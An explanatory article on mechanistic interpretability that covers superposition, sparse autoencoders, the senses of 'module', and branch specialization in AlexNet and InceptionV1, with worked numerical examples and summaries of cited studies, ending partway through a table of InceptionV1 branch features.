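# Modules, branches and feature dictionaries: ways of dividing a neural network to explain what it computes

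## Features, modules and two ways of dividing a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows. Training encodes that procedure in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read it from them directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to reverse engineering, in which researchers take an object apart, propose a role for each part, and then check their proposals. The first step matters a great deal because a badly chosen part may have no role that anyone could describe.

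Some researchers look for modules, which are parts of the network itself, such as groups of neurons that connect mainly with one another. Others record the numbers the network computes while it runs and learn a dictionary of recurring patterns in them, each of which is a candidate feature.

### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output, called its activation, varies with the input, while the weights and biases stay fixed once training ends.

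The activations of a layer with m neurons form a list of m numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space represents a fixed proportion among the neurons, such as the second neuron rising by two for every one that the first rises. The dot product w · x measures how far an activation x extends along a direction w of length one. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Nearly everything below uses it.

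Most current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps one long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that a direction written by one layer stays in this sum until a later layer cancels it. The twentieth layer can therefore use what the third layer wrote. In the two language models that *Talking Heads* examines, earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from those subspaces.

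In theory, a single coordinate of the residual stream should have no particular meaning, because no nonlinear function acts on it separately. This prediction has failed in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute the failure to the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately. The case for neurons is clearer, because the ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, which gives training some reason to align a meaningful property with that neuron. Researchers naturally began their search for parts with neurons.

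### Features and the superposition hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "curve" or "text in German". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths f1 and f2, and their directions are w1 and w2, the activation is f1 w1 + f2 w2. Only this adding of scaled directions has to be linear, so the network may use many layers of nonlinear computation to work out whether a text is German.

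The definition of a feature is loose. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and tentatively favour one based on the neurons of sufficiently large models. Sharkey and colleagues still count the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's main open questions.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated features, so a network's neurons do not themselves form a dictionary with one feature per entry. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual example from vision is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

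One hypothesis, called superposition, is that this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, giving them overlapping directions. A space with m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. When one of two features with nearly perpendicular directions is present, the other seems slightly present too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

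Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such an arrangement. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones along directions at right angles and dropped the other three. It kept more features when they were sparse, letting their directions overlap. The researchers considered it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

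Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie exactly along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features do not interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without referring to neurons. In their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover the strength of each one to a stated accuracy.

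Bricken and colleagues calculate that training can also favour a mixed neuron where superposition is impossible. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines the next word. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes to the mixed neurons of a real trained model.

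### The sparse autoencoder

If the features do lie along overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing what the features are. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that leaves the network under study unchanged.

1. Run the trained network on a large body of text or images, and record its activation x at one chosen place for every input.
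2. Encode each activation as a longer list of numbers: z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e). The entries of z are the latents. Each row of the matrix W_e is a direction that one latent looks for, and the bias b_e sets how strong a match it needs before it becomes active.
3. Rebuild the activation from the latents: x̂ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is one entry of the dictionary, a direction in the original activation space.
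4. Adjust W_e, b_e, W_d and b_d to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + …), averaged over all the recorded activations.

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Because the ReLU keeps every latent at zero or above, the penalty is the sum of the latents multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The researcher also picks the number of latents, so a dictionary of 4,096 entries doesn't show that the layer holds 4,096 features.

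Details differ between versions. Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder's bias from x before encoding it, which is equivalent to using a different b_e. Implementations usually fix the columns of W_d at length one. Otherwise, training could halve every latent and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Even with that precaution, the penalty makes latents too small. Suppose an activation is a times a single dictionary direction, and let z be the value of the corresponding latent. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent is too small by λ/2 however well the dictionary fits. Several later designs are meant to remove this shrinkage or to control sparsity more directly. The TopK autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input.

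Sharkey and colleagues note that authors use "feature" for several different ideas, including the entries of a learned dictionary. Calling these entries "latents" is meant to avoid assuming that they match features of the network. An investigation has to establish whether a given latent does.

### Three features in two neurons

A small case shows how reading features from shared neurons works, and where it goes wrong. Take three features and two neurons, and give the features directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

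w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

The neurons here may take negative values. The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so both are polysemantic. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5. We can read the features with three latents, z_i = ReLU(w_i · x). This is the encoder above with the three directions as its rows and no bias.

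| Strengths of the three features | Activation x | Latents z |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.43) | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature present, the reading is perfect. The raw dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. With two features present, they interfere with each other. Each subtracts half its strength from the other's reading, and both come out at 0.5. In the third row, the stronger feature hides the weaker one completely. In the last row, the three directions cancel, so the network's activation is the same as if no feature were present. Shi and colleagues, who work through the cases of one and three active features, observe that no decoder can tell this last input from an empty one.

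Sparsity makes the bad rows rare. If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of inputs with any feature have more than one. If each occurs on half of all inputs, the figure is 57%, and the arrangement is nearly useless.

The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. Shi and colleagues show this with an even smaller example, in which a single neuron stores two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. When each feature is present 1% of the time, a ReLU readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features become.

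Sparsity also helps choose between explanations. There are more latents than neurons, so many sets of strengths produce the same activation. In the example, w1 + w2 + w3 = 0, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation x. The strengths (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 1, 1) all give the activation (1, 0). Their sums are 1, 2.5 and 4, so penalizing the sum selects the first.

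A search for the non-negative strengths with the smallest sum that reproduce x exactly would do better than the one-step latents in the table. It recovers (1, 1, 0) correctly, along with every other combination in which at least one feature is absent, so the activation still held the information that the one-step latents lost. Bricken and colleagues decided against such searches, partly because a sparse autoencoder scales more easily to very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a strong solver might recover information that the network itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder resembles an ordinary layer of the model, so it should be able to recover roughly what such a layer can.

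All this assumes that each feature is a single direction, that the features' strengths add up, and that only a few features are present at a time. Some representations do not appear to fit these assumptions. Shi and colleagues cite work in which a language model's representations of the days of the week form a circle in a plane, although that interpretation is contested. An autoencoder trained on such activations will still return a dictionary and may reconstruct the activations well.

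A sparse dictionary may not match the features the network uses. Using one latent for "red triangle" is sparser than using one for "red" and another for "triangle", even if the network represents color and shape separately. Enlarging the dictionary can also split one latent into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A low loss therefore shows that the dictionary reconstructs the activations accurately with few active latents, but not that those latents are the network's own features.

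### Three senses of "module"

Broadly, a module is a part of a network that does a distinguishable job and interacts weakly with the rest. This description covers three narrower meanings, and a part can fit one without fitting the others.

In the structural sense, a group of neurons is a module if the connections within it are dense or strong and the connections leading out of it are few or weak. One can identify such a module from the weights alone, without running the network, but this doesn't show what the module does.

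In the functional sense, a module is a part of a network that does one job. To test for this by ablation, researchers remove or weaken a part, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see what the network can no longer do. If removing a group of neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its grammar intact, the group is a module for arithmetic. Checking the grammar is necessary because removing a large part at random will also ruin arithmetic. Ablation can also miss parts that do a job, because when two parts duplicate each other, removing either one does little harm.

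A module can also be defined architecturally, as a branch, which is a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to information in parallel branches. The designer specifies the branches before training, so they don't have to be discovered, but training may or may not give each one a distinct function. Transformers have little of this branching, because every layer writes to the same residual stream and later layers can read all of it.

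Sharkey and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that the designer's other units, the neurons, attention heads and layers, do not serve as modules in the functional sense. (An attention head is the component of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another.) Heads are polysemantic, as neurons are. A whole layer is too coarse a unit, and some representations appear to spread over several layers. Researchers are therefore looking for groupings that the architecture does not mark, including parameter components, which are pieces of the weights that add up to the original weights.

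### What is represented and what does the work

A dictionary describes what the network represents on a given input, using a small set of active latents that changes from sentence to sentence. A proposed module identifies the neurons or weights that do the computation, and these stay the same for every sentence.

Sharkey and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of dictionaries. A network's mechanisms lie in its weights and nonlinear functions. Activations are the inputs and outputs of those mechanisms, so a list of active features doesn't explain how the network computed them or how it uses them next. Transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, partly close this gap, but they provide only a substitute for the layer. Modules have the opposite weakness. If we learn that a certain cluster of neurons handles arithmetic, we know where to look but may still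 not know how the cluster represents a number.

Superposition makes the weights between two directions in a feature dictionary an unreliable measure of how strongly one feature acts on the other. Suppose the earlier example of three features in two neurons also has a neuron in the next layer that serves only to detect the first feature, with incoming weights (1, 0). The connection from the second feature to this neuron is −0.5. A researcher could conclude that the second feature is evidence against the first, but the number only reflects the angle between their directions.

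In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights. They see these weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model as a whole.

Researchers have to test by experiment how far the two divisions agree. If they agree, a branch or cluster should hold features of a recognisable kind, and features that do similar work should depend on the same weights. If they do not, a researcher could have a complete dictionary for a layer and still not know which of its weights to remove to stop one behaviour without affecting the others.

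## Branches in AlexNet and InceptionV1

The earliest evidence that training can give each branch of a network a job of its own came from a hardware constraint.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet, the image classifier whose success did much to start the current era of deep learning. To train it efficiently, they split its first two layers between two graphics processors (GPUs). The two parts could not exchange information until after the second layer.

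In a convolutional network such as AlexNet, each neuron applies a small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image and therefore detects the same pattern wherever it occurs. The first layer takes in the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so its kernels can be displayed as tiny pictures. Most of these kernels were black and white on one GPU and coloured on the other. Krizhevsky and his co-authors reported that this happened in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although which GPU had the coloured kernels could vary.

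The kernels divided into two kinds, although nobody had specified this division. The black-and-white ones were mainly Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges or stripes of one width and orientation. The coloured ones responded to broad patches of colour.

*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether the same thing happens elsewhere. Kernels in deeper layers do not look like pictures, so the researchers used feature visualization, synthesizing an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The split between colour and black and white continued in AlexNet's second layer. In the later branched layers, they saw only dozens of small clusters of similar neurons, each in one branch or the other, and could not be confident that these were more than noise.

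### The 5×5 branches of InceptionV1

A clearer case came from InceptionV1, another image classifier. It has nine blocks, each with four parallel branches. The branches differ in kernel size, and the network concatenates their outputs before passing them to the next block. In the branch with the largest kernels, a layer of 1×1 kernels first reduces the previous block's output to far fewer channels, and a layer of 5×5 kernels then processes the result.

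Identifying what a branch specializes in requires a list of what its neurons detect. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families such as curve detectors, fur detectors and colour detectors in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. Two of those layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, are Inception blocks.

In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons but contains all nine that distinguish coloured from black-and-white regions. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons but contains all 30 that respond to curves or to shapes made of curves, such as circles, spirals and S-shapes. It also has a disproportionate number of the layer's boundary, eye and fur detectors. In the next block, mixed4a, the 5×5 branch appeared to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but Voss and colleagues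 could not give counts because they had no full catalogue of that layer.

"Branch Specialization" reports that specialization is easiest to see when a branch makes up a small part of its layer. A branch with an eighth of the layer's neurons can hold just a few kinds of feature, whereas one with half of them must hold many.

### Chance, categories and kernel size

Suppose that the nine colour detectors of mixed3a had landed anywhere in the layer at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The probability that all nine would fall among the 32 neurons of the 5×5 branch is

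C(32, 9) / C(256, 9) = (32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 2.5 in a billion. For the 30 curve-related neurons the same calculation gives about 2 × 10⁻²³. Voss and colleagues state both results as upper bounds, of one in 10⁸ and one in 10²⁰.

These figures depend on families that people defined after looking at the neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues call the families "ad-hoc, human defined collections". They suspect that some are real and describe many others as categories of convenience. They sorted neurons partly by their connections to the previous layer, and neurons in one branch share a bottleneck, so the families may not be independent of the branches.

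Selective reporting is a smaller problem than the resemblance between neurons in a family. Even if the researchers had tried 10,000 pairings of a family with a branch, the chance of at least one coincidence this extreme would be only about 1 in 40,000. But neurons that resemble one another may not count as independent draws. If the nine colour detectors amounted to three independent draws, they would all land in the 5×5 branch by chance about once in 560 tries. The curve result is stronger, because its probability would be below one in ten million even if its 30 neurons amounted to ten draws.

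So chance is a poor explanation, at least for the curves, but the calculation cannot distinguish between the other explanations. The 5×5 branch is separate from its neighbours and also has larger kernels. A curve takes up more room than a dot, so curve detectors might end up in that branch simply because they need larger kernels.

Voss and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If kernel size determined which features a branch contains, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curve features and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does.

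The reply compares only two layers. It shows that kernel size alone does not determine which family goes where, but kernel size may still have some influence. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports that the 5×5 branches of several later blocks all favour animal features, as one would expect if kernel size mattered. AlexNet provides better evidence that branches can specialise without a built-in cause. Its two branches could swap roles from one training run to the next, so a built-in difference between them cannot explain the split.

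### How training could divide the work

Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop turns small initial differences between branches into specialties. For example, one branch may happen to start with slightly more colour information in its first layer. Its second layer can read only from that first layer, so it can build colour detectors more easily than anything else. Once it has them, better colour information in the first layer lowers the network's error further, so training strengthens that information. In InceptionV1 the loop could run through the bottleneck, since every neuron in the 5×5 branch depends on the bottleneck's few channels.

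They offer this as an intuition and did not test it. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, examined the role of gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. They studied networks whose output f(x) is the sum of the outputs v_1(x), v_2(x), … of several branches. The branches have identical designs and differ only in their random starting weights. For a weight w_k in branch k, the gradient of the loss L is a product of two factors:

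∂L/∂w_k = (∂v_k/∂w_k) · (∂L/∂f).

The factor ∂L/∂f depends on the error of the whole network and is the same for every branch, while ∂v_k/∂w_k measures how sensitive branch k is to its own weight on this input. If the branches together already give the right answer, the shared factor is zero and no branch changes. Otherwise, the branches that respond to the input change most.

In a small example of how this can divide a task, each branch is a single neuron with output ReLU(w_k x), and the target y is 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. The weights start at w_1 = 0.5 and w_2 = −0.5, and the loss is ½(f − y)².

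- On x = 1, the first branch outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0. The shared factor is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Only the first branch is sensitive to its weight here, so only w_1 changes, and it rises towards 1.
- On x = −1, only the second branch is active, and w_2 falls towards −1.
- When the weights reach 1 and −1, the error is zero on both inputs and learning stops. Each branch handles one input and is silent on the other.

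The two branches divide the inputs only if their weights start with opposite signs. If both weights start positive, for example, neither branch ever responds to x = −1, and training fails. With random signs, all the weights start with the same sign half the time when there are two branches, but only once in 512 starts when there are ten.

Brokman and Gilboa trained a similar network 1,000 times for each number of branches from 2 to 30. Each neuron had a bias and a nonlinear function that never quite switches off. The success rate rose with the number of branches and was close to 100% with ten or more. In a second toy task, the number of active branches stayed almost constant as the total grew.

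They observed something similar in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier had 16 branches of about 80,000 weights each. Some branches specialized in certain classes, and others contributed almost nothing. Some specialties spanned several classes. One branch was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another about whole-body shots of the same animals. In an image generator with nine branches, different branches supplied fur texture, whiskers, eyes and noses, or the lighting of a face.

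The mathematical part of Brokman and Gilboa's argument concerns the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The entry for two weights measures how much changing one alters the gradient on the other. If the entries linking different branches are near zero, changing the weights in one branch hardly affects learning in the rest. Brokman and Gilboa measured this table for the first-layer weights of their classifier and found it almost block-diagonal, with one block per branch. They conjecture that this is because a trained branch is insensitive to most of its own weights on most inputs.

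They call the analysis preliminary, and it is incomplete. Branches can learn independently without acquiring functions that a person would recognize. The analysis is also limited to branches whose outputs are added together at the end of the network, whereas InceptionV1 joins its branches repeatedly in the middle.

### Why the same split returns

Neither the feedback loop nor the gradient explains why branches specialize in such similar ways across networks. Voss and colleagues found the same division between colour and black-and-white filters when they retrained AlexNet and when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two. They also found it when they trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet, the labelled photographs on which AlexNet was trained. They add that branches specializing in curves seem common too, but they carefully characterized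 only the one in mixed3b.

They propose that the division already exists in networks without branches. Colour neurons in one layer may connect mostly to colour neurons in the next, and Gabor filters mostly to neurons that detect edges. If so, when a designer splits the layer into two branches, these groups can separate along that split.

They tested this with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They first took the absolute value of every weight, because a strongly negative weight connects two neurons as much as a strongly positive one does. A made-up table of absolute weights shows what the method does. The columns are first-layer neurons and the rows are second-layer neurons.

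| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Gabor 1 | Gabor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The SVD writes such a table as a sum of simpler tables, starting with the largest. Each simpler table pairs a pattern over the columns with a pattern over the rows, and these patterns are the singular vectors. Here the largest table, with size 6, pairs the two colour neurons with A and B. The next, with size 4, pairs the two Gabor filters with C and D. Shuffling the rows and columns would not change the groups, so the method works without anyone specifying in advance which neurons belong together.

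In the real weights, the first singular vector separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, both in a network trained on ImageNet and in one trained on Places. The second seemed to follow spatial frequency, or how fine or coarse a pattern is. Voss and colleagues inferred that a layer with more than two branches should also divide by frequency. They built a small network whose first layer had four branches and found a high-frequency black-and-white branch, a mid-frequency one that was mostly black and white, a mid-frequency colour branch and a low-frequency colour branch.

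This successful prediction is the best support for their explanation, although they state it cautiously and show only one such network. Any table of weights has a largest singular vector, so the informative result is that this one lines up with colour. This alignment shows a possibly gradual tendency in how neurons connect, not a clean border between two modules. It covers only the first two layers, so it does not show that the curve detectors of mixed3b would form a group in a network without branches. Later researchers searched for such groups throughout a network by clustering its neurons.

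### Residual blocks as parallel branches

Architectures with explicit branches have become less common since InceptionV1, but residual networks have become very common, and Voss and colleagues argue that these have branches of a kind. A residual network is a chain of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running sum. If the input is x and the first two blocks compute f1 and f2, the sum after both is

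x + f1(x) + f2(x + f1(x)).

The second block takes the first block's output as input, so the blocks are not strictly parallel. But if f1(x) makes little difference to what the second block computes, the last term is close to f2(x), and the sum is close to x + f1(x) + f2(x). The two blocks then act like branches with the same input.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) rewrites a residual network as a collection of paths. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Removing parts of trained networks showed that the paths do not depend strongly on one another. In a network with 110 layers, most of the gradient during training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) notes that residual networks tolerate deleting and reordering blocks after training, even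 though deleting one block removes half of all paths.

These results support reading the blocks as parallel, but they are not evidence of specialization, because a network whose blocks all did much the same thing would also keep working if one were removed. Voss and colleagues report that blocks typically specialize in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152, but they give no counts like those for InceptionV1. The specialization may arise because a block's exact depth matters little in such networks.

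They also see an advantage in residual blocks, which need fewer weights to mix information than ordinary branches do because each block reads from and writes to one shared sum. For that reason, they expect the sum to be unusually polysemantic, and they advise researchers to look closely at the neurons inside the blocks.

### Controlled tests of specialization

Voss and colleagues based all their findings about AlexNet and InceptionV1 on inspecting neurons and weights, and did not ablate any branches. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021), an anonymous workshop submission, reports branch ablations in small networks with two branches. The networks' task was to identify two properties of each computer-generated striped patch, such as the angle of the stripes and the average colour.

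In one experiment, a convolutional branch suited the angle task, and a fully connected branch, in which every neuron receives input from the whole image, suited the colour task. In all ten training runs, each task was handled entirely by the branch that suited it. Changing the relative importance of the tasks made no difference.

Other experiments used two identical convolutional branches, with angle and size as the tasks. The table gives the average squared error on the angle task; lower is better.

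| Training | Both branches | Better branch alone | Other branch alone | Neither branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, tasks together | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Identical branches, tasks together | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.338 |
| Identical branches, tasks alternating every epoch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Identical branches, tasks alternating every ten epochs | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

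Identical branches still tended to specialize, so specialization does not require a difference in design. When training stayed on one task for ten epochs (passes through the training data) before switching, both branches contributed to both tasks. The network also did much worse under that schedule, so the result does not show that unspecialized branches work just as well.

In other experiments, separation was often not enough to make modules specialize. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained pairs of modules with 25 neurons each. Each module saw one of two handwritten digits. The network had to output one digit if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit if not. In principle, each module needed only to recognize its own digit and pass on a single bit indicating whether it was odd or even.

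The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. In this set-up, a standard measure of structural modularity is Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which runs from 0 for fully connected modules to 0.5 for completely separate ones. Even above Q = 0.4, where at most about 11% of the possible connections remain, the modules specialized only weakly, and specialization rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. It was also stronger when the modules were small and when the two digits varied independently.

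These findings can be reconciled with AlexNet, whose branches have no connections between them for two layers. That is the extreme at which Béna and Goodman's modules did specialize. But their result is evidence against assuming that a group of neurons has its own job because few connections leave it. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) reports a similar failure to specialize in recurrent networks with two groups of neurons and a task with two independent parts. Without an extra training constraint that pushed the groups apart, the neurons responded to a mixture of both parts.

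In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided hidden layers of 512 neurons into 4, 8 or 16 groups and, for each image, kept active only the group with the strongest response. An added loss term, which did not use the class labels, encouraged one group to respond clearly more strongly than the others to each image, and the groups to be used evenly over many images.

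On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. When the researchers kept all groups active during training, the groups still preferred certain classes, but they relied on one another and did not work well alone. A group can therefore clearly prefer one kind of image without being a self-contained part that does one job.

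### From a branch to its neurons

A researcher who wants to study curve detection in mixed3b can start with the 96 neurons of the 5×5 branch and ignore the other 384. The label "curve branch" is useful for narrowing the search in this way, but only 30 of the 96 neurons are curve-related. Removing the whole branch to stop the network from detecting curves would also remove the other 66.

The label also doesn't explain how any of these neurons works. *Curve Detectors*, another article in the same series as *Branch Specialization*, describes properties of ten curve neurons in mixed3b that can't be inferred from their branch. Each neuron responds most to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover all orientations. They largely ignore brightness, texture and colour.

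Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced the weights of one black-and-white detector in mixed3a and found that almost all its large weights were negative and came from neurons that detect colours. The detector becomes active when none of those colours is present. Two neurons in the same branch and family could compute their outputs in quite different ways, and a researcher would have to read their weights to find out.

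Those calculations can also span branches. The four branches of mixed3a rejoin before mixed3b begins, so a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b can use output from any of them. The boundary detectors in that branch, for example, combine several cues, including differences in colour and in the fineness of texture.

All these counts classify individual neurons, assigning each to a single family. They leave out any feature whose direction is shared among neurons in several branches, so they cannot show which branch, if any, such a feature belongs to.

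## Sparse autoencoders applied to InceptionV1's branches

A sparse autoencoder can supply candidate features that a count of neurons misses. One latent can draw on neurons in several branches, and researchers can measure how much of it lies in each. They have tried this in the early and middle layers of InceptionV1.

### What the dictionary found in the early layers

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had catalogued neuron by neuron. Most positions in an image, such as those in the background, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet picture, favouring those with large activations. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many latents as there were neurons.

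The main discovery was a set of additional curve detectors. Earlier work had described the curve neurons as covering every orientation, but Gorton used computer-drawn curves of many orientations and radii and found orientations at which no neuron responded. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to the orientations those neurons missed.

The dictionary also split up neurons that had been hard to interpret. The original cataloguers could not interpret one neuron in the second layer, which the autoencoder divided into latents for brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A boundary neuron in mixed3b that responded more strongly to fur on one side became a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur.

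A "double curve" neuron in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split less cleanly. It divided mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent weakened and the two single-curve latents grew stronger.

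This result fits Gorton's suspicion, but a sparser description cannot establish that the network represents the two curves as separate features. A 2026 rereading of InceptionV1's neurons re-examined what such neurons represent. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its cases as examples, without systematically testing how typical they are.

### Measuring how much of a latent lies in each branch

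To save compute, Gorton first trained sparse autoencoders on only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, assuming that each feature would be in the branch with the most suitable kernel size. Gorton then trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b and found that many latents were spread across branches. An autoencoder limited to one branch cannot recover these properly.

The measurement uses the decoder matrix, in which each latent has a column with one number for every neuron in the layer. Grouping the neurons by branch divides this column into slices. The squared norm, or squared length, of a slice is the sum of its squared entries. The slices' squared norms add up to that of the whole column, so each branch's share can be expressed as a percentage.

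Take an invented latent whose slices have norms of 0.9 and 0.1 in two branches and zero in the others. The shares are

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 99% and 0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 1%.

This latent lies almost entirely in the first branch. If both norms were 0.5, the latent would be split evenly between the branches, and assigning it to either one would be arbitrary. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the same idea to transformers. It cuts each latent's direction into one slice per attention head and uses the slices' norms to estimate which heads write the latent.

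In mixed3b, the most concentrated latent had about 80% of its weight in the 5×5 branch, and some latents had almost none there. Gorton notes that the latents concentrated in that branch were disproportionately curve detectors, which agrees with the 2021 neuron counts. In preliminary experiments, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, but in mixed5b, the last Inception block, only a small fraction of latents were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

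These percentages leave out negative weights, so a latent could score highly for the 5×5 branch even if it also had large negative weights on neurons in other branches.

The agreement about curves matters because the two methods use different units. The 2021 counts relied on neurons with one clear meaning, while a dictionary can also include features carried by polysemantic neurons. But someone still has to decide what each latent detects, so the evidence depends partly on human categories.

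### The middle layers

Bozoukov applied this approach to the next five blocks, mixed4a to mixed4e, in a paper for a workshop at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. The paper used TopK (also called k-sparse) autoencoders with k = 32.

Bozoukov also tied the weights, making the decoder matrix the transpose of the encoder matrix. Like TopK, this was meant to reduce the number of dead latents, which rarely or never activate and leave part of the dictionary unused.

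Each dictionary covered a whole layer, because Gorton had found so many features spread across branches, and had 16 latents per neuron. Bozoukov trained each one on about a billion activation vectors, each of which lists all of a layer's activations at one position. The training set included the ten vectors with the largest norms from each image.

To interpret a latent, Bozoukov used feature visualization and looked at ImageNet photographs that activate it to different degrees. The visualizations were often very abstract in these layers, so the photographs helped determine what they showed. The table lists the resulting descriptions beside the branch sizes from *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the network.

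| Branch | Neurons | Features Bozoukov found |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4a, 5×5 | 48 of 512 | Complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b, 5×5 | 64 of 512 | Animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left |
| mixed4c, 5×5 | 64 of 512 | A mixture of animal poses and general animal features |
| mixed4d, 5×5 | 64 of 528 | Animal parts and features of particular species |
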